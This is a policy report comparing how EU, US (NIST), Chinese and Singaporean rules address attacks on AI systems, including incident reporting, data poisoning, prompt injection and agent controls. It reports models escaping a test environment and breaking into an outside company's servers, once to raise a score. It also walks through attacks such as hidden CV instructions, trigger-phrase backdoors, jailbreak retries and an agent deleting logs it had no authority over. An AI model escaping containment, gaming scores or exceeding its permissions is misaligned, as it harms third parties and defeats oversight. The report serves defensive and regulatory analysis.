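In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal test of cybersecurity skills. With no outside attacker involved, they compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

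Most security rules assume that an AI model is the target of an attack rather than the attacker. Article 15 of the EU AI Act refers to "unauthorised third parties", which hardly describes a provider's own model. The EU code of practice includes AI models in its definition of insider threats, and its annex calls for sandboxes. But the stated purpose of the sandboxes is to stop a model from copying its own weights out, and a model can attack someone else's servers without moving its weights. The closest provision in the California and New York laws has developers describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and it is separate from the provision on cybersecurity.

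OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped guide the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the office to use its powers more actively. The office did not yet have its enforcement powers in July, so it could not have fined OpenAI at the time if the company had stayed silent.

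Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report is disputable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, with a five-day reporting deadline. But under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority.

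Damage to a company's servers could count as serious harm to property, which would make the July incident reportable under both the Act and the code. If a model instead broke into a server without damaging anything, the incident would fit the code's category but might not meet the Act's definition. A provider that had not signed the code could then argue that it had nothing to report. It could argue the same if its weights had been copied but not yet misused, which is when an early warning is most needed.

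Signatories may also have to report milder cases by updating the Model Report. The code gives a near miss, defined as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not, as an example of grounds for an update. The provider must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. However, an update is necessary only if the near miss materially undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable, and the provider makes the initial judgment on that.

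Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The only other category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, so from January a similar escape would probably not have to be reported there either.

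## The NIST documents in the United States

The California and New York laws let developers of frontier models choose their own security measures, and Congress has not set a federal minimum. NIST, a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, provides the most detailed federal advice, which is spread across many documents. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) scheduled a one-hour panel on eight projects and programmes, including a risk framework, a taxonomy of attacks, a profile for secure software development and a test platform.

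The newest documents also use different terms. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST therefore now calls its draft Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile on the project page, where "generative SI" means generative AI.

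### Security as one trait of trustworthy AI

NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others are valid and reliable, safe, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. Organisations have to balance all seven, because a highly secure but unfair system is still undesirable.

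The chapter defines a resilient system as one that withstands unexpected events or degrades safely, and a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". The definition of security fits conventional cybersecurity better than AI-specific attacks, many of which come from people who have permission to use the system. The chapter names adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data "through AI system endpoints". The last phrase covers someone who extracts a model by querying it, but not an employee who copies the model file. The chapter does not mention prompt injection, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT had been public for only two months when it was published.

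The practical part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The item on security, Measure 2.7, is a single sentence stating that security and resilience "are evaluated and documented". The preceding item, on safety, is much more demanding, as the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance.

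An organisation can satisfy Measure 2.7 by evaluating its security and documenting the results, even if the security is very poor, but it would still have to deal with the risk under the manage function. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", so an auditor can't simply count the missing ones. Researchers who audited the framework have found gaps in its coverage of security, and NIST is now revising the framework.

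### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is more useful for describing an attack precisely. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, access and knowledge.

An attacker who uses a sticker to make a classifier misread a road sign is attacking a predictive system, which classifies or forecasts instead of producing new content. The attack takes place after deployment and aims to compromise the system's integrity. The attacker controls the input and may have a full copy of the model (a "white-box" attack) or only its answers to queries (a "black-box" attack). The job applicant who hides instructions in a CV also attacks a system's integrity after deployment, but that system is generative. The applicant controls a document that the model reads, and needs to know almost nothing about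 the model.

These differences affect the choice of defence. Keeping the weights secret makes the sticker harder to design but doesn't hinder the applicant. Checking the training data for tampering would stop neither attack, because both target a finished model.

Vassilev and colleagues number the attacks and index them separately for predictive and generative AI. Only the predictive index includes evasion, model extraction and "energy-latency" attacks, which make a model waste computation. Companies that sell access to language models, however, have at least as much reason to worry about model extraction as those that use predictive AI. Prompt injection appears only in the generative index, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because it can disrupt a service, change an answer, leak data or get around the owner's limits.

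Other documents can use the numbers to refer to an attack exactly, but a number can cover less than its name suggests. Data poisoning is NISTAML.013, and for predictive AI this number appears only under availability, which covers poisoning that makes a model generally worse. Backdoor poisoning has its own number. A contract for a predictive system that required protection against NISTAML.013 could therefore omit backdoors by accident.

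The taxonomy also notes that many defences have been broken, and it discusses the trade-offs between robustness, accuracy and other qualities. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on what the system is for.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents its proof as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. If no fixed set of safeguards is complete, one test before release isn't enough, and an auditor also has to check how the organisation looks for and responds to new attacks.

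Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to the taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index, according to a NIST bulletin (2026).

### The documents meant for practical use

NIST has written or started four documents that are closer to instructions.

| Document | Main readers | Status |
|---|---|---|
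| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Final since July 2024 |
| Secure development profile (SP 800-218A) | Developers and buyers of AI models | Final since July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Any organisation that manages cybersecurity risk | Draft of December 2025; comments under review in November 2026 |
| Control overlays for AI (COSAiS) | Organisations that use the SP 800-53 controls | Outline of January 2026; no overlay listed by the end of May |

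The generative AI profile applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative models. It lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. One of the risks is information security, which includes both attacks on generative AI and criminals' use of it to attack other computers. The profile covers direct and indirect prompt injection and mentions the confidentiality of model weights.

SP 800-218A extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for ordinary software. It adds tasks that such software doesn't need, such as checking training data before use, and recommends that developers protect model weights from unauthorised access and modification. It is the most concrete of the finished documents, though voluntary.

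The Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies another older document, the Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as protecting stored data, but does not prescribe methods. The profile has three focus areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, and only Secure concerns attacks on AI systems.

NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. An August report by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*, still listed the profile as a draft. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

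The overlays build on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53. This is a large catalogue of controls against hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and other threats. Organisations select the controls they need and fill in the blanks that many of them contain. An overlay is a ready-made selection of controls for one kind of system, with some of the blanks filled in.

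In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced "implementation-focused guidelines" for AI. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI and agents. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay and asked which controls to add. At the end of May, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed only one related publication, the attack taxonomy. NIST (2025) also thought a table linking SP 800-53 controls to SP 800-218A practices would help developers, but described it as "resources pending".

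### Following poisoned data through the documents

Suppose a federal agency fine-tunes a model to sort benefit appeals by urgency, using a public collection of old letters. Before the agency downloads the collection, an attacker adds letters that all contain the same unusual phrase and are labeled "urgent". Anyone who knows the phrase can then use it to get their appeal marked urgent.

| Document | What it asks for | What an auditor could check |
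|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | An evaluation of security, and a contingency plan for failures in high-risk outside data | That both exist |
| Attack taxonomy | Nothing; it describes the attack and possible defences | Nothing |
| Generative AI profile | Red teaming that includes data poisoning | That testers tried it |
| SP 800-218A | A search for signs of poisoning, and records of where data came from | The records and the search method |
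| Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes such as intact data, with notes on AI | Whatever measures the agency chose |
| SP 800-53 | Detection of unauthorised changes to information the agency specifies | Tools, settings and test results |

The agency could follow the AI Risk Management Framework by writing a report that mentions poisoning. The generative AI profile would add a test, but testers would probably miss the backdoor if they didn't know the phrase that triggers it.

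SP 800-218A would help the agency more. It recommends that developers track the origin of their training data, where they know it, and document which data have no known origin. The agency would have to identify the letters whose authors it didn't know, and could then leave them out or read them closely. An auditor could pick 50 letters at random and ask for their records. The search for signs of poisoning is harder to audit because SP 800-218A sets no pass mark, so one developer might run a careful statistical analysis while another skims a few files.

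Of the NIST documents, SP 800-53 has the wording that is easiest to check compliance against. Control SI-7 requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, with a blank for specifying which software and information it covers. An overlay could fill the blank with "training data and model weights". Under the companion guide, SP 800-53A, assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the mechanism. For SI-7, an assessor could change one letter in a test copy and see whether this triggers an alert.

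SI-7 wouldn't catch this attack, because the letters were already bad when they arrived. Another control, SR-4, is more relevant because it requires records of where specified components and data came from. But NIST doesn't include SR-4 in any of its three standard baselines, the sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency applies it only by choice or because an overlay or another rule adds it. An overlay would help most against this threat by adding SR-4 and specifying training data in it.

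Changes to stored files are therefore the form of data poisoning that is easiest to write a control for, and conventional cybersecurity already covers them. Deciding whether to trust an outside dataset still takes judgement, and an auditor can more easily check that someone made that judgement than whether it was correct.

Other organisations have begun to connect the threats NIST describes to security controls. At MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) proposed SAFE-AI, a method for selecting and assessing controls against AI-specific threats, based on NIST standards and MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue. The Secure Controls Framework, a non-governmental catalogue, maps the actions in NIST's generative AI profile to its own controls. For example, it links the action of listing an organisation's generative AI systems to a general control on asset inventories, which auditors know how to check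 but which doesn't prevent poisoning attacks.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

All of these documents are voluntary for private companies with no government contracts, but federal agencies must use SP 800-53. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires agencies to follow NIST's mandatory standards, and one of these, FIPS 200, requires them to use SP 800-53 controls for most of their systems. This also applies to systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf. A senior official must authorise each system before use, and can refuse if the assessment results are poor.

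An agency's AI system is an information system, so these rules already apply to it, but the standard baselines were not designed around AI-specific attacks. A new overlay would bind an agency only if the agency adopted it or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, told it to do so.

NIST has two frameworks with similar names. The Risk Management Framework is its process for selecting, assessing and authorising controls. It is compulsory for agencies and much older than the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. A supplier whose contract mentions only "the NIST RMF" should ask which one the agency means.

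Defence systems go through a similar process under an instruction of the Department of Defense (DoD). A DoD guide supporting the instruction explains how to tailor controls to AI systems, from acquisition to disposal. The process is compulsory, but the guide uses "should" and is therefore advisory. It also responds to the passage in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that refers readers to NIST's older cybersecurity documents, so part of that framework has in effect reached the people who approve military systems.

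Companies are more likely to encounter NIST's documents through a contract. NIST SP 800-171, for instance, lists requirements, drawn largely from SP 800-53, for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A standard clause in defence contracts makes it binding on the contractor, though it has no legal force by itself. A contractor that lies about its compliance can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has also been phasing in a certification programme, under which some contractors assess themselves and others need an outside assessor.

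Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a similar security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks including data poisoning in the supply chain, tampering, and the theft of AI systems, and must build on existing programmes such as the certification scheme. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules to require contractors to follow the framework.

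The act would thereby make protection against data poisoning a condition of sale, where previously data poisoning was only listed in a taxonomy. But the act lets the Pentagon decide which measures to require. If the Pentagon writes something like SI-7 and SR-4 with the blanks filled in, an assessor will be able to fail a contractor. If it only requires contractors to evaluate and document their security, as in Measure 2.7, almost any contractor could pass.

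A NIST document can also lose force when a policy that relies on it is withdrawn. In 2022, OMB told agencies to obtain signed statements from software suppliers that the suppliers followed certain practices from the Secure Software Development Framework. SP 800-218A extends that framework to AI, so the statement would have been an obvious place to add checks on training data. OMB withdrew the general requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what to ask for. An agency buying an AI model can still require SP 800-218A in the contract, but its staff have to know about the document and think it is worth the effort.

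Voluntary documents may also matter in court. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A customer whose data leaked through a chatbot could then argue that the company ignored precautions NIST had published. That argument would be weaker while the profile is a draft, and weaker still where the profile only offers points to consider.

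Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company accused of a violation can in some circumstances defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile. The profile lists just over 200 suggested actions but no minimum set, so a court would have to decide how many are enough.

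## China's framework and standards

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, whereas NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate traits. A Chinese text on *anquan* can therefore list model theft, leaked home addresses and politically forbidden answers together, whether or not an attacker caused them.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654-2025, is the main Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services. It was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its original English title contains the words "basic security requirements", but translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" because most of the text is about accidents and unforeseen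 problems and little is about sabotage. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that drafted the standard, calls its other main AI document a "safety" framework in English, although that framework covers attackers more than the standard does.

### Which attacks the framework names

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, a year after version 2.0. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the work. The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

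The framework's stated principle is that development and *anquan* (safety and security) matter equally. It makes innovation the "first priority", treats preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal, and calls for stricter measures where risks are higher. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the 中国信息通信研究院, a government research academy, explains that AI needs separate treatment because its risks take more varied forms than those of networks and data, its defences are still experimental, and it is harder to test.

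The framework divides AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing systems. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. Derivative risks are effects on society, up to and including the loss of human control. It places most attacks on AI systems in the first class and attacks on agents and robots in the second.

| Target | Attacks named |
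|---|---|
| Models | Adversarial examples; malicious instructions in inputs; altered weights; backdoors; removal of an open model's safeguards |
| Data | Tampering with training data, or with the documents, web pages and agent memories a finished model reads; extraction of personal data |
| Computing systems | Theft or alteration of weights; hijacked training runs; deliberate waste of computing power |
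| Agents | Stolen credentials; impersonation; hijacked goals; poisoned tools; contaminated or stolen memories |
| Robots | Adversarial examples; sensor interference; false signals |

This list is broader than the one in ETSI's EN 304 223, which doesn't mention the theft of weights or attacks that run up computing costs. The main omission among the inherent risks is model extraction.

*Anquan* means both safety and security, which affects how the framework describes an attack. Under "injection attacks", the framework describes adversarial examples and malicious instructions that bypass a model's guardrails so that it "outputs illegal information". This covers a jailbreak but not the CV with hidden instructions, which only gets a candidate a higher score. The CV attack fits better under agents, where the framework lists goals hijacked by outside interference.

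The same class includes invented answers, biased algorithms and chip shortages caused by other countries' export controls. A company that can't get chips has an availability problem, though few Western engineers would call an export ban a security flaw. Chinese uses the same word for both.

The framework also covers models that carry out attacks without being instructed to. It cites industry reports of a model that escaped its test environment and broke into an outside system to improve its score. The reported case closely resembles the July incident at OpenAI.

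### Countermeasures, and who should take them

Each version of the framework pairs its classes of risk with technical countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes some fairly concrete examples from version 2.0. Under that version, developers should leave sensitive data out of training to keep knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, and should install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to prevent loss of control.

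The countermeasure for open models is much weaker. Version 2.0 warns that a flaw in an openly available model can spread to every product built on it, but says only that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The framework identifies a real form of model poisoning but gives engineers no specific steps to take.

Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC data centre, acknowledged a similar gap in testing after version 3.0 was released, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. Wang said routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails were still lacking. The plan is for companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to spot-check them.

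Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework had separate advice for each type of organisation. Version 2.0 instead gives advice for each stage of a system's life and has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for developing models, building applications, running them and using them, and distinguishes the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users.

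### The thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025

The standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets many more numerical requirements than the framework. It applies to organisations that offer generative AI services to the public. Most of its thresholds concern content, which is checked against a list of 31 risks. The list includes incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, but it does not include attacks on models.

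| What the provider or assessor checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Records for data the provider collected itself | 1,000 items | Every item has a record |
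| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 5% and 90% limits are requirements in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so an assessor could justify a different procedure.

For testing, the appendix also requires a provider to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for generated content, updated monthly. The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can also fail by refusing to answer questions on those subjects.

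### Which rules would stop an attacker

Four requirements are plainly about attackers or the flaws they exploit. Providers must:

- audit the development frameworks and code they use, and fix vulnerabilities
- regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any they find
- continuously monitor inputs to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks
- separate the training environment from the live service, to prevent leaks and improper access

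The third requirement covers prompt injection, which no provision of EN 304 223 mentions. None of the four requirements sets a pass rate. For backdoors and malicious inputs, the assessor reads the provider's plans and records but doesn't try an attack. A provider could therefore pass with a detector that misses most injections, as long as it had documented the detector and kept the logs. The Chinese standard also suggests fine-tuning as a way to remove a backdoor, although some backdoors survive it.

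The content tests give limited protection against jailbreaks because they measure average behaviour and an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 95% of forbidden requests, and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 wordings has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Providers must also limit how often a user can enter illegal or unhealthy information, and take measures such as suspending the service once the user reaches that limit. This would hinder a persistent attacker, although they could open another account.

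The standard has an entire chapter on training data, but its requirements never mention data poisoning. The content filter would rarely catch poisoned data. In the earlier example of a US agency that sorts benefit appeals, the poisoned letters contain nothing illegal, so they would count as acceptable. A manual sample would probably not include any of them. If an attacker altered one item in every 100,000, a random sample of 4,000 would contain an altered item only about 4% of the time.

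The rules on records are more useful. A provider must keep collection records for data it collects itself, and assessors check them for details such as time and source. EN 304 223 only recommends recording these details. If a dataset consists of web addresses, the Chinese standard treats the pages behind them as data the provider collected itself, so they need records too. That would help a developer trace poisoned pages. The rules seem to have been written with licences and websites' bans on crawling in mind, not poisoning, but they are one of the better defences against it.

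GB/T 45654-2025 names fewer attacks than the framework but requires measures against most of those it names. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* concludes that China's generative AI standards, taken together, reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 support that reading. However, the standard treats a chatbot's spreading prohibited content and its leaking users' data as equally failures of *anquan*, so the drafters had no reason to separate the two.

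### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which companies may ignore unless something else makes it binding. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general chatbots. This filing procedure comes close to making recommended standards binding.

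GB/T 45654-2025 is written mainly for these services and, according to its introduction, supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A provider could in theory demonstrate the *anquan* of its service another way, but it would be asking officials not to use the standard designed for that assessment. By comparison, no regulator expects to receive the results of assessments against EN 304 223.

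The standard covers only generative AI services offered to the public, so a model that a bank builds only for its own staff falls outside it, even if that model reads customers' emails and is exposed to prompt injection. CSET's translators question how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The authorities issued the standard in April 2025 but did not post it on TC260's website until 30 June, four months before it took effect, which left outsiders little time to prepare. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and many other companies knew about it earlier because they helped write it.

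### What the amended Cybersecurity Law adds

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI in a new Article 20. The article requires the state to support research on AI and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and *anquan* (safety or security) supervision. Its second paragraph also supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

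Article 20 gives regulators a statutory basis for supervising AI, but it places no duty on companies and doesn't mention specific attacks. Providers are more likely to feel the effect of the amendment's higher penalties. It raised the maximum fine for neglecting general network security duties to 10 million yuan, for the most serious consequences. A company that runs a chatbot is also a network operator, so it could now face a larger fine for leaving a server unpatched. Poisoning and prompt injection are still left to standards and the filing procedure.

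### Agents and a first mandatory standard

Chinese authorities turned their attention to AI agents in 2026. In March, in a notice carried by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, the industry ministry consulted on 121 planned industry standards. One covers the security of applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. On 8 May the CAC and two other government bodies issued opinions on the use and development of agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a distinct subject of governance. The Wire's *China's landmark framework for agentic AI and why it matters* reports that China's industrial strategy calls for 70% adoption of agents across smart devices and public services by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which gives the authorities an economic reason to move quickly.

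The framework followed in September with a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. In June, the regulator for banks and insurers issued them separate guidance on developing and using AI securely, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

The planned standard with the most legal force covers basic *anquan* requirements for agent applications. The national standards administration approved the plan for it in July, according to the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese engineering research centre. The standard will be mandatory (GB rather than GB/T), and the bulletin calls it the first of its kind in the world. Only the plan to write the standard has been approved, so it isn't yet settled whether an agent will have to pass a test against hijacked goals and poisoned tools, or whether its provider will again only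 have to show an assessor a plan and some logs.

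## Singapore's guidelines and the first guidance on AI agents

China's standards use one word for safety and security, and cover both. Singapore's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, which the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published in October 2024, are narrower. They cover attacks on AI systems and explicitly exclude fairness, transparency, AI safety and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. A year later, the CSA was consulting on an extension to cover AI agents, because companies had begun to use them and a prompt injection can make an agent send money or delete files.

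### Principles in one document, controls in another

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA)'s *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) announced two documents. The guidelines contain principles for system owners, the people in an organisation who are responsible for a system, and the companion guide contains practical measures. CSA wanted the guidelines to provide "evergreen principles", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA seeks comments on draft guidelines and companion guide* (2024). Most updates for changes in technology would therefore go in the companion guide.

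The guidelines follow a system through planning and design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance, and end of life. The law firm Alston & Bird notes the reason for this structure, which is that hardening the model alone doesn't protect the system around it. Before choosing any measures, the owner carries out a risk assessment in four steps:

1. Assess the security risks to the AI system.
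2. Decide which to address first, given their impact and the resources available.
3. Choose and implement measures against them.
4. Reduce the remaining risk further, or accept it.

The procedure resembles the one in the European draft standard, but no authority will ask to see the results.

CMS's *Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issues security guidelines for AI systems* highlights three of the attacks in the guidelines: data poisoning, evasion and probing a model for sensitive data. The companion guide draws on MITRE's *ATLAS* and OWASP's lists of risks for machine learning and generative AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, which described the consultation draft. These sources also cover prompt injection.

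Because of the exclusions, a bank's security team can follow the guidelines without first settling what counts as a fair loan decision, and CSA could later add material on agents without reopening that debate. But agents make the boundary between safety and security harder to maintain.

### How an agent turns text into action

A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step. Any of those results may contain text that a stranger wrote, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can change what the agent does next.

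Access control doesn't catch this, since the request comes from an account with permission to make it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these changes and payments look like a trusted agent's normal work. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", where someone with few permissions gets a program with many to act on their behalf.

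In another example from the guidance, no tool is compromised. An employee tells a software update agent to apply a patch and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no authority over those logs, but the agent deletes them because it can write to the whole file system.

### Singapore's framework and addendum

Two Singaporean bodies have written guidance on agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital sector, produced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026), the launch announcement of 22 January, describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts as advance limits on risk, human accountability,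 technical controls, and end-user responsibility.

An organisation following the guidance first chooses a suitable task and limits the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It gives the agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone is accountable for what it does. It also decides which steps a person must approve. Technical controls include tests before deployment and a list of services the agent may contact. End-users need to know what the agent can do, and may need training.

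The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework applies to agents an organisation buys as well as those it builds. A small firm therefore has good reason to ask a supplier, before signing the contract, which permissions an agent needs.

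CSA's addendum focuses more narrowly on attacks. The agency released a draft for consultation on 22 October 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). It is also voluntary. Owners read it alongside the 2024 documents, so the life cycle, the four-step risk assessment and the earlier advice to log inputs such as prompts still apply.

The draft addendum added a method for the first step. The owner maps the agent's workflow and traces how untrusted data moves through it, a technique known as taint tracing. Suppose a recruiter's agent reads CVs, summarises them and drafts emails to candidates. The CV comes from a stranger, so it is untrusted. The summary may repeat text from the CV or be influenced by instructions in it, so the owner treats the summary and the draft email as untrusted too. If the agent can also send the email, or open other candidates' files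 while writing it, the workflow needs a barrier at that point. The owner can remove that permission or have a person check the message. This analysis doesn't require an estimate of how often prompt injection succeeds, which is useful because no reliable estimate exists.

### Stricter advice from five countries

The joint guidance came out on 1 May 2026, between IMDA's framework and CSA's final addendum. Its most striking advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies even suggest considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing before giving it to an agent. For organisations that go ahead, they recommend more than 100 practices, including these:

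- **Identity.** Each agent has its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry. Systems refuse any agent or key that the registry doesn't contain.
- **Permissions.** An agent gets the minimum access for its task, preferably with credentials that expire when the job ends. Software checks its authority at every request, not just at start-up, and the agent can't change its own privileges.
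- **Approval.** The system's designers or operators decide which actions need a person's consent, and the agent has no say in this. Such actions include system resets and the deletion of important records.
- **Logging.** The record covers tool calls, use of memory, decisions and changes of privilege, as well as inputs and outputs. Agents have no write access to the logs, and a request to delete a log waits until a person has reviewed it.

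The rule on log deletion would have stopped the update agent, but the registry would not have, because the agent's identity was genuine.

The guidance also covers attacks that older texts omit. "Sponge" attacks make an agent use up computing power or paid calls to other services, and the guidance recommends limits that interrupt long-running tasks. Attackers may also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Models tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so the agencies want descriptions in a standard, neutral format.

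The opening advice partly conflicts with the rest of the guidance, since an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for the rule that a high-stakes action requires the agreement of several agents and a person. The agencies acknowledge that agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence, so they presumably expect many readers to go beyond the restriction. They also don't rank the practices, which gives little help to a local council with one part-time security officer that can't implement 100 measures and has to choose among them. In a shorter notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed live monitoring, logs and a means of halting an agent, which is closer to a list that such a council could use.

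### Agreement on controls, disagreement on scope

Singapore and the five countries agree on the essentials: organisations should limit an agent's access before deployment, have people approve consequential actions and extend their existing security practices instead of starting again. The joint guidance explicitly treats AI security as part of conventional cybersecurity, and CSA achieves much the same effect by issuing an addendum.

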